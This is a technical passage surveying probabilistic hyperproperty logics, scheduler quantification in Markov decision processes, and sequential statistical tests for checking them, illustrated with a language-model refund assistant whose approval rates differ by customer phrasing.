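`P( P(bad | env) > 0.4 ) > 0.1`

The formula is true when the system's failure probability is above 0.4 in more than 10% of environment histories. The overall failure rate isn't enough to determine whether this holds. A system that fails with probability 0.05 in every history has the same overall rate as one that fails with probability 0.45 in one of nine equally likely histories and never in the others, but only the second satisfies the formula.

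The usual definition of conditional probability usually can't be applied to an infinite history, because a single infinite history usually has probability zero and the definition would divide by zero. Intuition isn't a reliable substitute. Suppose a random point on a globe lies on a given great circle. If the circle is the equator, one would expect all stretches of equal length to be equally likely. If it consists of two opposite meridians, one would expect the point to be near the equator more often than near a pole, since a strip between two meridians is widest at the equator. But any great circle can be described either way, depending on where one puts the poles, so intuition gives conflicting answers for the same circle.

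Disintegration, a tool from measure theory, avoids the ambiguity by fixing the conditioning variable in advance. It assigns a distribution to each value of that variable so that these distributions average out to the original one. Such an assignment always exists for infinite traces, and any two of them differ only on a set of histories with total probability zero. The conditional probability of an event given one particular history is therefore not well defined, but the share of histories for which it exceeds 0.4 is. For almost every history, this conditional probability is also the limit, as n grows, of the ordinary conditional probabilities given the first n steps.

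No algorithm can decide every DTL formula. The proof uses the known result that no algorithm can always decide whether some finite sequence of observations makes a hidden event more likely than not. Carelli and Finkbeiner give algorithms for two fragments of DTL.

**The linear fragment** allows equalities between probabilities that depend on finite histories, and the requirement that such an equality hold with probability 1. It contains the noninterference formula. The algorithm needs only finitely many checks, even though there are infinitely many histories. An observer's knowledge after a given history is a list of weights, one for each state, and each new observation multiplies the list by a matrix. Each side of the equality gives one such list, and the condition is linear in the products of the two lists' entries, so the algorithm can check it on a spanning set of these products. The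 running time is polynomial in the size of the chain and exponential in the size of the formula. But the dimension of the vector space in the proof grows with the cube of the number of states, and that cube is more than 10¹⁶ for the 255,000-state chain of Gross and colleagues.

The requirement of exact equality is a more basic problem for language models. A trained model will hardly ever produce exactly equal probabilities, and the fragment cannot express a tolerance of 0.05.

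**The qualitative fragment** allows conditions on infinite histories, but only the outermost probabilities can have thresholds other than 0 and 1. One could require that the system is certain to fail in at most 10% of environments, but not that it fails with probability above 0.4 in at most 10% of them. The known bound on the memory needed is a tower of exponentials whose height grows with the number of alternations in the formula. A single "until" counts as two alternations, which gives a tower of height three. With base 2 and an input of size 4, that bound is 2^65,536. The algorithm also requires each state to have its own combination of labels and the environment to be unaffected by the system, which excludes a customer who reacts to the assistant's replies.

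### Quantitative Hyper-Logic: minimum, maximum and average

The logics so far return true or false. Quantitative Hyper-Logic (QHL), which Ahmadian and Torfah proposed in August 2026, returns a number. Its formulas have the following parts:

- a constant or a function f(π₁, …, πₖ) of one or more runs, such as a running time, or a function that is 1 if two runs agree and 0 if they don't;
- MAX π. Φ, MIN π. Φ and E π. Φ, for the largest, smallest and expected value of Φ when π ranges over the possible runs;
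- sums, differences and absolute values of formulas.

A quantifier can also be restricted to certain runs. For example, E π′~same(π, π′) averages only over runs π′ that are related by "same" to an earlier run π, which amounts to conditioning on that relation.

With phrasing A and the function *agree*, the quantifiers give four different numbers:

| Formula | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| E π₁. E π₂. agree | 0.54 | how often two answers agree |
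| MAX π₁. E π₂. agree | 0.70 | how often the best fixed guess is right |
| MIN π₁. E π₂. agree | 0.10 | how often the rarest decision recurs |
| E π₁. MAX π₂. agree | 1 | every decision can recur |

HyperLTL formulas translate directly. "For all" becomes MIN and "there exists" becomes MAX, both applied to a function with values 0 and 1. The HyperLTL formula is true if the result is 1. A HyperPCTL* probability over two paths becomes two nested expectations.

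If each run includes the choice of phrasing, the refund requirement for approvals is

```
MAX π₁ . MAX π₂ .
  | E π₁′~same(π₁,π₁′) . approve(π₁′)
  − E π₂′~same(π₂,π₂′) . approve(π₂′) |
```

where "same" means "has the same phrasing". The runs π₁ and π₂ only supply the phrasings. The value is 0.04, which the shop can compare with whatever tolerance it likes.

Ahmadian and Torfah's formula for probabilistic noninterference has the same shape but contains a mistake. Its inner runs share only the *public* inputs of the outer runs, so the expectations average over the secret, and each expectation compares outputs with those of a different outer run. For the program `l := h` with a random secret bit, both expectations are 1/2, so the formula misses the leak. For a harmless program that ignores its secret and outputs 1 with probability 0.7, the formula gives a difference of 0.4. The inner runs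 must also share the outer run's secret, and both expectations must refer to the same output.

QHL cannot express some properties that HyperPCTL* can. Its arithmetic on expectations is linear, so it cannot express logarithms or entropy. It can still express products of probabilities, since 0.70 × 0.66 is the expected value of a function that is 1 if two independent runs both end in approval and 0 otherwise. QHL does not allow comparisons inside a formula, so the nested thresholds of HyperPCTL* have no exact counterpart. Runs also can't branch off at an unknown later moment. Ahmadian and Torfah accept these limits because they want to test systems that they can only run from outside. For the same reason, their sampling method covers runs only up to a fixed length.

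MAX and MIN over runs also have a drawback specific to language models. Unless the sampling settings cut off unlikely tokens, a model gives almost every text a positive probability, so the maximum is taken over nearly every possible text. The maximum answer length, for example, would be the longest the system permits. A worst case over phrasings or other inputs is more informative about the model.

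### AHyperPCTL: runs at different speeds

The copies in HyperPCTL advance together, so timing matters whenever a formula relates two runs step by step. For a language model, each step is a token, and two answers with the same decision rarely reach it at the same token position.

Suppose two customers use phrasing A, and each run's decision comes at one of 20 token positions, all equally likely and independent of what the decision is. The decision's label then stays on for the rest of the run. The probability that both runs end with the same decision is 0.54. The probability that they have the same labels *at every moment* is only 0.54/20 = 0.027, because the decisions must also come at the same token position.

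Gerlach, Dobe and colleagues (2023), in *Introducing Asynchronicity to Probabilistic Hyperproperties*, extended HyperPCTL with stutter-schedulers. A stutter-scheduler is a rule that decides at each step whether a run moves on or repeats its current state. It may have a memory, but it must not hold up the run forever. The new logic, AHyperPCTL, quantifies over such rules. For the program with two threads, the requirement on the final value 1 is

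```
∀κ . ∀σ(κ) . ∀σ′(κ) . ∃τ(σ) . ∃τ′(σ′) .
  (init_τ ∧ init_τ′ ∧ h_τ ≠ h_τ′) →
    P(F (fin_τ ∧ (l=1)_τ)) = P(F (fin_τ′ ∧ (l=1)_τ′))
```

with a matching line for the value 2. Here κ is the scheduler that picks which thread moves, and τ and τ′ are the stutter-schedulers. (The published version omits *fin*, with the same effect as in the HyperPCTL preprint.)

With a fair coin as the scheduler, the probability of a final 1 was 1/4 for h = 0 and 1/16 for h = 1. If the counting thread idles the first two times the scheduler picks it in the run with h = 0, it needs four picks in both runs, and both probabilities are 1/16. (The paper has the other thread wait instead, which would widen the gap.) The formula therefore means that adding delays could make the program secure, not that the program is secure as written.

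In a Markov chain, which has no scheduler of its own, stuttering changes when events happen but not their probabilities, so it can't hide the difference between 0.70 and 0.66. It also helps align texts only to a limited extent. Two stutter-schedulers can't depend on each other, so they can't delay a short answer to match a long one. The decisions of two independent runs will coincide every time only if each comes at a time fixed in advance.

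Gerlach and colleagues prove that AHyperPCTL is strictly more expressive than HyperPCTL and that no algorithm can decide all its formulas. Restricting the schedulers and limiting how long a run may wait makes the problem decidable, but their tool can still only handle models with a few states. For text, choosing larger steps is usually simpler. If one step of the model is a whole answer, as in the five-state refund chain, the number of tokens no longer matters.

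### What each logic can express

The table also includes the logic PHL, which *Probabilistic Hyperproperties of Markov Decision Processes* (2020) introduces for systems with choices. PHL keeps quantifiers over paths separate from probabilities because arbitrary nesting of probabilistic and temporal operators would make model checking undecidable.

| Logic | Variables stand for | Example of what it can express | What it lacks |
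|---|---|---|---|
| HyperPCTL | states | two starting states lead to approval equally often | directly nested temporal operators; keeping one run while drawing another |
| HyperPCTL* | paths | most first answers have a good chance of recurring | quantifiers over states, except by listing them; conditioning on every history |
| PHL | schedulers and paths | two ways of making the choices lead to equal probabilities | probabilities nested inside temporal operators |
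| DTL | no separate runs | secrets never help to predict the next output | names for independent runs, unless the model contains several copies |
| QHL | traces | the largest gap in approval rates between phrasings | thresholds inside formulas; logarithms; branching in mid-run |
| AHyperPCTL | schedulers, states and stutter-schedulers | suitable delays would make the outcomes equally likely | directly nested temporal operators; delays that depend on another run |

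## Markov decision processes and quantification over schedulers

An assistant that answers users, calls tools and reads web pages depends on text that other people supply, and often nobody knows how likely each possible text is. A Markov chain cannot model such input because it requires a probability for every step. A Markov decision process (MDP) allows some steps to be choices with no assigned probabilities.

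### Choices and schedulers

Each state of an MDP has one or more available actions, and each action has its own distribution over next states. A scheduler picks an action at each step. Fixing the scheduler leaves only chance, so the system becomes a Markov chain. A *memoryless* scheduler uses only the current state, while one with memory can use the whole run so far. A scheduler is *deterministic* if it always picks a single action and randomized if it may draw one at random.

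These differences can change the answer to a question about probabilities. *Probabilistic Hyperproperties with Nondeterminism* (Ábrahám, Bartocci and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with two states, where the question is whether some scheduler reaches the second state with probability exactly 1/2. In the first state, action α leads to the second state, which is never left, and action β leads back to the first. A memoryless deterministic scheduler reaches the second state with probability 0 or 1. A memoryless randomized scheduler that picks α with probability 0.01 at every step also reaches it with probability 1, because it can repeat the choice until it picks α. A scheduler can reach it with probability 1/2 by choosing between α and β with a fair coin at the first step and, if the coin selects β, choosing β forever, which requires both randomness and memory.

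We can model a language model agent as an MDP by fixing its weights, instructions and sampling settings. When the agent writes, only one action is available, and the next token is sampled at random. When a user, a tool or a web page supplies text, each possible text is an action. The scheduler chooses among these texts, so it represents the environment, and a requirement that holds for all schedulers holds whatever the environment does. In reinforcement learning, by contrast, the agent usually picks the actions and the environment is random.

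If the state is the whole text so far, a memoryless scheduler can already use everything in the conversation, so memory adds nothing. But a scheduler may then also use information that a real environment wouldn't have. For example, someone who wrote a web page last week can't adapt it to today's conversation, but some schedulers can. A proof for all schedulers therefore covers every real environment, but a counterexample may depend on a scheduler that no real environment could match.

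### What the two logics quantify over

Ábrahám and colleagues extended HyperPCTL to MDPs by putting quantifiers over schedulers in front of the quantifiers over states. Each state variable names the scheduler that its run follows. With κ for schedulers and σ for states, as before, the refund requirement for approvals becomes

```
∀κ . ∀σ(κ) . ∀σ′(κ) . (init_σ ∧ init_σ′) →
    P(F approve_σ) − P(F approve_σ′) ≤ 0.05
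```

Both runs follow the same scheduler κ here. To allow two different schedulers, the formula would begin with ∀κ₁ . ∀κ₂ . ∀σ(κ₁) . ∀σ′(κ₂).

The order of the quantifiers matters when one is existential and the other universal. The grammar puts schedulers before states, so ∃κ . ∀σ(κ) means that one scheduler has to work from every state. The reverse order, which the grammar doesn't allow, could give each starting state its own scheduler. Ábrahám and colleagues note that the reverse order would make sense for users who adapt their input to what they observe in other runs.

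Whether runs should share a scheduler depends on what the scheduler represents. In a program with several threads, an attacker may control the order in which the threads run. Security then requires that two runs with different secrets look alike under any scheduler they share. In a second example, the scheduler represents the secret itself. An RSA encryption program processes its key bit by bit and takes longer when a bit is 1. The model treats the bits as the scheduler's choices, so each scheduler represents a key. Security then requires that any two schedulers produce the same distribution of running times.

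PHL, the logic from *Probabilistic Hyperproperties of Markov Decision Processes*, also begins with schedulers, but then quantifies over paths instead of states. The expression ∀π:κ means "for every path π that is possible under κ". Such quantifiers can restrict which schedulers a formula compares. For two robots in a warehouse, for example, the formula

```
∀κ₁ . ∀κ₂ . (∀π₁:κ₁ . ∀π₂:κ₂ . G(move1_π₁ ↔ move1_π₂)) →
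    P(F (goal1_κ₁ ∧ ¬goal2_κ₁)) − P(F (goal1_κ₂ ∧ ¬goal2_κ₂)) ≤ ε
```

compares only joint plans in which the first robot makes the same moves. It limits how much the second robot's plan can affect the first robot's chance of having the goal to itself.

### One model, two answers

A small extension of the refund example shows what sharing a scheduler means. The assistant approves the request at once with probability 0.40 under phrasing A and 0.32 under phrasing B. Otherwise, it fills in a standard form that omits the customer's wording and passes the form to a second program. This program looks up the refund policy on a web page that someone else controls. It approves the request with probability 0.5 if the page shows a lenient policy and 0.4 if the page shows a strict one.

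The MDP has seven states: A, B, the lookup, the two versions of the page, approval and non-approval. Only the lookup involves a choice. With the lenient page, the approval probabilities are the familiar ones, 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.5 = 0.70 for A and 0.32 + 0.68 × 0.5 = 0.66 for B. All the combinations are:

| Page after A | Page after B | Approval for A | Approval for B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| lenient | lenient | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.04 |
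| strict | strict | 0.64 | 0.592 | 0.048 |
| lenient | strict | 0.70 | 0.592 | 0.108 |
| strict | lenient | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.02 |

A memoryless scheduler can't distinguish A from B at the lookup, since both lead to the same state. If both runs share such a scheduler, only the first two rows are possible, so the requirement holds with a tolerance of 0.05. If each run may have its own scheduler, the third row is also possible and the requirement fails. The formula then no longer isolates the effect of the wording. It would fail even for two customers who both use phrasing A, because the page alone can change the approval probability from 0.70 to 0.64.

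Memory removes the difference between the two readings. A shared scheduler with memory can show the lenient page to runs that began in A and the strict page to runs that began in B, which again gives a gap of 0.108. A tester who wants to keep the page fixed can therefore use HyperPCTL with memoryless schedulers. Alternatively, PHL can state the condition explicitly. One adds a start state in which the scheduler picks the phrasing, and writes

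```
∀κ₁ . ∀κ₂ . (∀π₁:κ₁ . ∀π₂:κ₂ .
      G((lookup_π₁ ∧ lookup_π₂) → X(strict_π₁ ↔ strict_π₂))) →
    P(F approve_κ₁) − P(F approve_κ₂) ≤ 0.05
```

This holds even though the schedulers have memory. The formula needs the part about *lookup* because some runs end in approval without any lookup. A premise that required all pairs of paths to have the same page labels at all times would therefore always be false, and the formula would hold for any assistant of this kind, however unequal its decisions.

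### Why no algorithm works in general

An ordinary PCTL requirement on an MDP, such as "the probability of failure is below 0.01 under every scheduler", is easy to check. Only the largest possible probability matters, and at least one of the finitely many memoryless deterministic schedulers attains it.

Whether a HyperPCTL formula holds can depend on probabilities between the minimum and maximum over schedulers. The formula ∀κ . ∀σ(κ) . *init*_σ → (P(F a_σ) < 0.5 ∨ P(F a_σ) > 0.5) holds exactly when no scheduler gives a probability of 0.5 of reaching *a* from an initial state. In the two-state example above, the extreme schedulers give probabilities 0 and 1, and only a scheduler with both memory and randomness makes the formula false.

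Both papers prove that no algorithm can decide all formulas of their logic. They start from probabilistic Büchi automata, which are machines that read an infinite sequence of letters and change state at random after each one. No algorithm can always tell whether some sequence makes such a machine visit its accepting states infinitely often with positive probability. To turn the machine into an MDP, one makes the letters into actions, so that the scheduler spells out the sequence. But a scheduler can normally look at the machine's current state before it picks the next letter, whereas a fixed sequence can't depend on it. The PHL formula

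`∃κ . (∃π:κ . ∀π′:κ . G(same letters on π and π′)) ∧ P(G F accept_κ) > 0`

closes this gap by requiring every path under κ to have the same letters, whatever the machine does.

Without the first condition, this would be a standard question that model checkers can answer. It is hard because the scheduler must ignore what happens in the system. But this condition is natural for an agent's environment, since the author of a static web page, for example, can't observe the agent. Dobe and colleagues suspect a deep connection between HyperPCTL and MDPs in which the scheduler sees only part of the state. They used HyperPCTL to verify the Monty Hall problem, where a contestant must pick a door without seeing the prize.

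### Memoryless deterministic schedulers

Restricting the quantifiers to memoryless deterministic schedulers makes both logics decidable, because one can try every scheduler. However, the number of schedulers grows exponentially with the number of states. An MDP with 20 states and two actions in each has 2²⁰ schedulers, about a million, and one with 100 such states has about 10³⁰.

Ábrahám and colleagues showed that checking HyperPCTL formulas with a single scheduler quantifier is NP-complete in the number of states for "some scheduler" and coNP-complete for "all schedulers". A problem is in NP if a proposed solution is quick to check, and in coNP if a proposed counterexample is. Here the solution or counterexample is a scheduler, and fixing it leaves a Markov chain that an algorithm can check in polynomial time.

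The hardness proof encodes the satisfiability problem of finding truth values for variables that satisfy a list of clauses such as "x₁ or not x₂ or x₃". One path through the MDP goes through the variables in order, and the scheduler chooses at each step whether the next one is true or false. Each clause has its own path, labeled with the values that would satisfy it. The formula requires each clause's path to agree with the scheduler's path at some step, so a scheduler that meets this requirement has chosen values that satisfy every clause.

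Rather than try every scheduler, Ábrahám and colleagues hand the search to an SMT solver, a program that looks for values that satisfy a set of logical and arithmetical constraints. Their encoding has:

- a variable for each state of the MDP, for the action that the scheduler picks there;
- a true-or-false variable for each part of the formula in each combined state;
- a numerical variable for each probability in each combined state, together with constraints of the form "if the scheduler picks these actions, this probability is the following weighted sum of the probabilities one step later".

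To prove a statement about all schedulers, one asks the solver for a scheduler that violates it. In the refund example, the constraints come down to

```
q = 0.5 if the page is lenient, q = 0.4 if it is strict
a = 0.40 + 0.60·q
b = 0.32 + 0.68·q
a − b > 0.05  or  b − a > 0.05
```

Neither version of the page satisfies the last line, so the solver finds no solution and the requirement holds. If it had found one, the values of the action variables would describe a counterexample.

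Loops need an additional constraint. If a state only leads back to itself, its equation is p = p, which any number satisfies, but its true probability of reaching a target elsewhere is 0. The encoding gives every combined state a second number, a kind of distance. A state's probability may be positive only if some next state is a target or has a smaller distance. Distances can't keep decreasing around a loop, so a state without a route to the target must get the value 0.

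The 2020 implementation used the solver Z3 on a laptop. These are its times for three security problems:

| Case study | Smallest model | Largest model |
|---|---|---|
| Two threads, one of which counts down a secret | 7 states, 0.9 seconds | 35 states, 28 minutes |
| RSA-style exponentiation with a secret key | 24 states, 6 seconds | 112 states, 43 minutes |
| Comparison of a guess with a secret password | 24 states, under 10 seconds | 140 states, 85 minutes |

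The 112-state model is for a key of only three bits, and its encoding already has about 176,000 variables. Solving time doesn't depend only on the number of states. A fourth case study, on whether coin tosses can imitate a die, took more than 16 hours for 20 states with many possible transitions. The 35-state thread model took twelve times as long as a 60-state model of the exponentiation program, which Ábrahám and colleagues attribute to the thread model's longer runs.

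HyperProb, the later tool by Dobe and colleagues, is about ten times faster on average. It uses the fact that many parts of a formula concern only one of the runs. For P(F *approve*_σ) in the refund formula, the solver then needs seven values, one per state, instead of 49, one per pair of states.

### Proving and refuting with memory

*Probabilistic Hyperproperties of Markov Decision Processes* keeps schedulers with memory, but the answer can be "unknown". It gives one procedure for proving formulas and another for refuting them. Both apply to formulas like the one about the robots, in which a condition on paths restricts the schedulers and the conclusion compares weighted sums of probabilities.

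The proving procedure replaces the separate schedulers with a single one that can observe all the runs at once, which makes the problem solvable by linear programming. The combined scheduler allows more behavior than separate schedulers could produce, so a bound that holds for it also holds for them. The converse can fail. Suppose one run tosses a fair coin, and in the other the scheduler picks heads or tails. With separate schedulers, the two match with probability 1/2 whatever the choice, but a combined scheduler can observe the coin and match it every time. The procedure therefore can't prove that the two match with probability at most 0.6, even though this is true for separate schedulers.

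The refuting procedure searches for a counterexample among deterministic schedulers with limited memory. One program generates schedulers that meet the condition on paths, and PRISM computes the resulting probabilities. If these probabilities don't violate the requirement, the search excludes those schedulers and continues.

The robot case study required that the second robot's plan change the first robot's chance of success by at most 0.25. The procedure found a counterexample in every arena, taking about 15 seconds for a model with 16 states and just under three minutes for one with 625. With three robots and 36 states, it took more than nine minutes, although the search needed only nine attempts. The first attempt took about four seconds and the ninth took almost eight minutes, nearly all of it spent finding a scheduler to propose.

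### The relational properties that are easy to check

Many requirements don't need the full power of these logics. Gerlach and colleagues study relational properties, which compare weighted sums of probabilities, each for an event on a single run. The event can be that the run reaches a set of states, stays in it, visits it infinitely often, or stays in it from some point on. The quantifiers over schedulers must be either all existential or all universal. The refund requirement is a relational property of this kind.

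Schedulers may have memory and randomness, and for a single comparison of reachability probabilities the method has four steps:

1. **Group the probabilities** by starting state and scheduler. A scheduler with memory can treat each starting state differently, so the method may handle every group as if it had its own scheduler.
2. **Turn probabilities into rewards.** For each group, the method builds a copy of the MDP that records which targets a run has already visited. The first visit to a target earns a reward equal to the weight of its probability in the formula.
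3. **Compute the largest and smallest expected reward** for each group, which is a standard problem.
4. **Add up the results** and compare them with the bound.

For the refund example, the approval probability lies between 0.64 and 0.70 from A and between 0.592 and 0.66 from B. The probability from A minus the probability from B therefore ranges from 0.64 − 0.66 = −0.02 to 0.70 − 0.592 = 0.108. Because 0.108 exceeds the tolerance of 0.05, the requirement fails for schedulers with memory, as before.

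The same calculation shows that some scheduler gives both phrasings the same probability of approval, because 0 lies between −0.02 and 0.108. At the start of the run, this scheduler chooses at random between the two extreme schedulers, picking the one for −0.02 with probability 27/32. Both phrasings then lead to approval with probability of about 0.649.

Memoryless deterministic schedulers cannot be mixed in this way, and Gerlach and colleagues prove that it is NP-complete to decide whether one of them makes two reachability probabilities equal. For general schedulers, the same question takes polynomial time. Restricting to memoryless deterministic schedulers therefore makes these simpler questions harder, even though it makes HyperPCTL decidable.

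With general schedulers, the main source of complexity is tracking which targets a run has visited, since m target sets have 2^m possible combinations. The problem is PSPACE-hard if the number of targets is unlimited, and the known algorithm takes exponential time. The problem can be solved in polynomial time if the number of different targets is fixed, if a run that reaches a target stays there, or if every probability has its own scheduler. The refund decisions are final, so they meet the second condition.

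The 2026 version also covers combinations of several comparisons and events that recur forever. One example is a protocol in which processes in a ring pass tokens to their neighbors, and tokens that meet merge into one. In a faulty variant, one process never passes on its token. Both versions end up with a single token with probability 1, so both pass the usual correctness check. Only the original meets the relational requirement that all processes be equally likely to hold a token infinitely often.

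Gerlach and colleagues report that their tool is orders of magnitude faster than the existing solvers on the general logics' benchmarks that fall within this class. The tool avoids self-composition and does not need to search through individual schedulers.

### Sampling schedulers

If a model is too large for any of these methods, one can draw schedulers at random and simulate the system under each. *Lightweight Verification of Hyperproperties* (Dobe, Schupp and colleagues, 2023) extends the statistical model checker PLASMA to do this for HyperLTL formulas on systems with choices. PLASMA represents a scheduler with memory by a single number, rather than the usual table with an entry for every possible history. At each choice, a hash function combines this number with the history, and the result determines the action. The same number and history always give the same action, so PLASMA can simulate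 the same scheduler repeatedly.

A sampled scheduler that violates a requirement refutes the claim that all schedulers satisfy it, and one that satisfies the requirement proves that some scheduler does. But sampling can't prove a claim about all schedulers, because it may miss rare violations. In the refund example with separate schedulers, one of the four combinations of pages violates the requirement, and ten random draws miss it about 6% of the time. If an agent instead reads 20 pages with two possible versions each, and only one of the million or so combinations is harmful, a thousand draws find it about 0.1% of the time. Sampling alone can neither prove nor refute a claim of the form "for every scheduler there is another such that …", because both require showing something about all schedulers.

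The verdict on each sampled scheduler is also uncertain, because it rests on a finite number of runs. If each test has a 1% chance of wrongly reporting a violation, a thousand harmless schedulers will produce about ten false alarms. A tester has to use a stricter threshold for each scheduler or retest the flagged ones on new runs. The same applies to test conversations for a language model agent, where each scripted user or planted web page is one scheduler out of a vast number. A failure on one of them is informative only if it recurs when the agent runs again.

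## Testing a formula on sampled tuples of runs

The size of the Markov chain makes exact checking of language models infeasible, but it matters little when one samples runs. Wang and colleagues tested a noninterference formula on a program with 100 threads, whose chain has at least 100! states, a number with 158 digits. The test showed a violation after about 650 samples and half a second on a laptop. Sampling also works without an explicit chain. *Rigorous Evaluation of Microarchitectural Side-Channels with Statistical Model Checking* (2025) proposes it for simulators that reproduce a processor cycle by cycle, because models simple enough for exact analysis often leave out the details that cause security problems.

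The basic case is a formula that compares one probability over a tuple of runs with a fixed threshold. (Tests that compare two probabilities build on it.) For example, the shop might require that two customers who both use phrasing A get the same decision more often than not:

`P^(π₁,π₂)[agree] > 0.5`

The true value is 0.54, but the tester doesn't know that.

### Draw, evaluate, count

The test repeats four steps:

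1. Draw a tuple. Here, that means sending phrasing A to the assistant twice.
2. Evaluate the relation on the tuple, with the result 1 if the two decisions agree and 0 if they don't.
3. Update N, the number of tuples so far, and T, the number of ones among them.
4. Stop if N and T are sufficient evidence for either answer. Otherwise, go back to step 1.

Each tuple amounts to one toss of a biased coin, no matter how many runs it contains or how complicated the relation is. Step 4 can therefore use any method for deciding whether a coin's bias is above a threshold.

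The coin comparison assumes that the tuples are independent of each other and, if the formula is about independent runs, that the runs within each tuple are also independent. If a tester compares run 1 with run 2 and then run 2 with run 3, the two comparisons share a run, so their results are generally dependent.

The part of each run that the formula refers to must also have bounded length. "Approval within 500 tokens" can be checked after 500 tokens, but a run without a decision so far might still satisfy F *approve* later. According to the PRISM manual page *Statistical Model Checking*, the simulator by default stops each path after 10,000 steps and reports an error if the formula is still undecided. A language model already has an output limit, but the tester has to decide in advance how to count answers that reach it without a decision, because two such answers would otherwise count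 as agreeing.

Finally, a person or program must be able to tell from the finished texts whether the relation holds. If a program extracts the decisions from the assistant's answers and gets some of them wrong, the test estimates how often the program's labels agree, which may differ from how often the actual decisions agree.

### Wald's test and its thresholds

Wang and colleagues use the sequential probability ratio test (SPRT), which Abraham Wald published in 1945. For a threshold θ, the tester chooses a half-width ε and assumes that the true probability p lies outside the indifference region, the interval from θ − ε to θ + ε. The test compares only the endpoints, p₀ = θ − ε and p₁ = θ + ε, which are the hardest values to tell apart under this assumption. The correct answer is more likely when p is further from θ.

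After N tuples with T successes, the likelihood ratio is

`R = (p₁/p₀)^T · ((1−p₁)/(1−p₀))^(N−T)`

R is how many times more probable the observed results are if p = p₁ than if p = p₀. The test returns "above" when R rises to an upper limit and "below" when R falls to a lower limit.

The limits follow from the error rates that the tester is willing to accept. Let α be the probability of answering "above" when p = p₀, and β the probability of answering "below" when p = p₁. Consider all the sequences of results that end with the answer "above". Each of them is at least as many times more probable under p₁ as the upper limit, because R has just reached it. Together they have probability 1 − β under p₁ and α under p₀, so (1 − β)/α is at least the upper limit. The same argument for the sequences that end with "below" shows that β/(1 − α) is at most the lower limit. Wald turned these inequalities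 into a rule:

- answer "above" when R ≥ (1 − β)/α;
- answer "below" when R ≤ β/(1 − α).

R usually overshoots a limit slightly, so the actual error rates differ a little from α and β. Neither can be much larger than intended. The first is at most α/(1 − β), which is 0.0101 when α and β are both 0.01.

*Lightweight Verification of Hyperproperties*, by Dobe, Schupp and colleagues, gives these thresholds correctly and adds a sampling budget after which the test ends without an answer. In the paper by Wang and colleagues, the appendix swaps α and β, and the main text gives (1 − β)/β as the upper limit. Both versions match Wald's when α = β, as in all of that paper's experiments, but can otherwise differ greatly from his. If α is 0.001 and β is 0.1, Wald's test returns "above" only when R reaches 900. The appendix's version returns "above" when R reaches 10, which makes a wrong "above" about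 a hundred times as frequent as intended.

### What the test costs

For the shop's formula, suppose the half-width is 0.01 and both error rates are 0.01. The test then compares 0.49 with 0.51, and the limits for R are 99 and 1/99. Each pair that agrees multiplies R by 0.51/0.49, or about 1.041, and each pair that disagrees divides R by the same number. The first power of 1.041 to exceed 99 is the 115th, so the test ends when one kind of pair outnumbers the other by 115.

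The expected number of pairs the test needs depends on how fast the lead of the agreeing pairs grows. Each pair adds p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 to it on average.

- If p = 0.90, the lead grows by 0.8 per pair, and the test takes 115/0.8, or about 144 pairs on average.
- If p = 0.54, as for phrasing A, the lead grows by 0.08 per pair, and the test takes about 1,438 pairs, or 2,875 answers from the assistant.
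- If p = 0.51, the lead grows by only 0.02 per pair. Allowing for the 1% of tests that end on the wrong side, the average is about 5,600 pairs.
- If p = 0.50, inside the indifference region, there is no drift at all. The test still ends, after 115² = 13,225 pairs on average, but its answer is a coin toss.

The required lead is inversely proportional to the half-width, because each pair changes R by less when the half-width is smaller. For a true value of 0.90 nothing else changes, so the number of pairs needed is also inversely proportional to the half-width. If the true value is at the edge of the indifference region, it moves closer to the threshold as the region shrinks. Reducing the half-width to a tenth then makes the required lead ten times as large and the lead grow at a tenth of the speed, so the test needs a hundred times as many pairs.

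| Half-width | Required lead | Pairs if p is at the edge | Pairs if p = 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 12 | 59 | 15 |
| 0.01 | 115 | 5,600 | 144 |
| 0.001 | 1,149 | 563,000 | 1,436 |

For other thresholds and small half-widths, the average is roughly

`θ(1−θ) · ln((1−α)/α) / (2ε · |p−θ|)`

if the two error rates are equal and p is outside the indifference region. In the case studies of Wang and colleagues, most of which compare two probabilities, a tenfold smaller half-width usually meant about ten times as many samples. With 20 threads, for instance, the average rose from 770 to 7,600. This is the pattern to expect when the true values are well away from the threshold.

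The half-width should depend on which differences matter to the shop. If p = 0.54, a half-width of 0.04 would reduce the number of pairs needed from 1,438 to about 356. But if p were 0.52, the 1% guarantee would no longer apply. The smaller half-width protects against errors at 0.51, but it is wasteful when p is 0.54, because the probability of a wrong answer is then about one in a hundred million, far below the 1% that the tester asked for.

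### Testing without an indifference region

*Statistical Verification of Hyperproperties for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Wang, Zarei and colleagues, 2019) introduces HyperPSTL, a logic for comparing runs of systems with continuous signals such as temperature or pressure. The paper tests HyperPSTL formulas with a method based on Clopper-Pearson confidence intervals. This method needs no half-width and assumes only that p does not equal θ. After each batch of tuples, it computes how probable such a lopsided result would be if p were exactly θ, and it stops when this probability falls below the desired error rate. For the shop's formula and batches of one pair, seven agreements in a row would suffice, because 0.5⁷ is about 0.008.

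One case study models a Toyota engine controller with some random variation in engine speed. The formula compares two runs and requires that, with probability above 0.99, their recovery times after a disturbance in the air-fuel mixture differ by less than 0.20 seconds. Wang, Zarei and colleagues needed about 300 samples for an error rate of 5% and 460 for 1%, which is almost exactly the minimum. Even if every sampled pair satisfies the relation, the test ends only when 0.99^N falls below the error rate, which happens at N = 299 for 5% and N = 459 for 1%. Across all settings, the average number of samples ranged from 59 to 460 for the engine controller, 28 to 610 for a simple thermostat, and 31 to 730 for queueing networks, which were tested with a nested formula.

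There is a gap in the published proof that the answer is wrong with probability at most the chosen error rate. A Clopper-Pearson interval has its stated reliability when the number of samples is fixed in advance, but this test checks the data repeatedly and stops at the first convincing result, so each check adds another chance of error. Suppose that p is just below 0.5, the error rate is 1%, and the test checks after every pair. The probability of wrongly answering "above" at the seventh pair is 0.0078. Sequences with ten agreements among the first eleven pairs add another 0.0034, which brings the total above 1%. The total keeps growing with more pairs, and can get arbitrarily close to 50% if p is close enough to 0.5.

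In the experiments, the answers were correct in at least 98 of 100 repetitions for every setting, but this is weak evidence that the test is reliable when the true value is very close to the threshold. A simple fix is to check the result only after 100, 200, 400, 800 pairs and so on, allowing an error probability of 0.5% at the first check and halving it at each later one. This keeps the total error probability at or below 1% but requires a somewhat larger sample.

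### The Bayesian test

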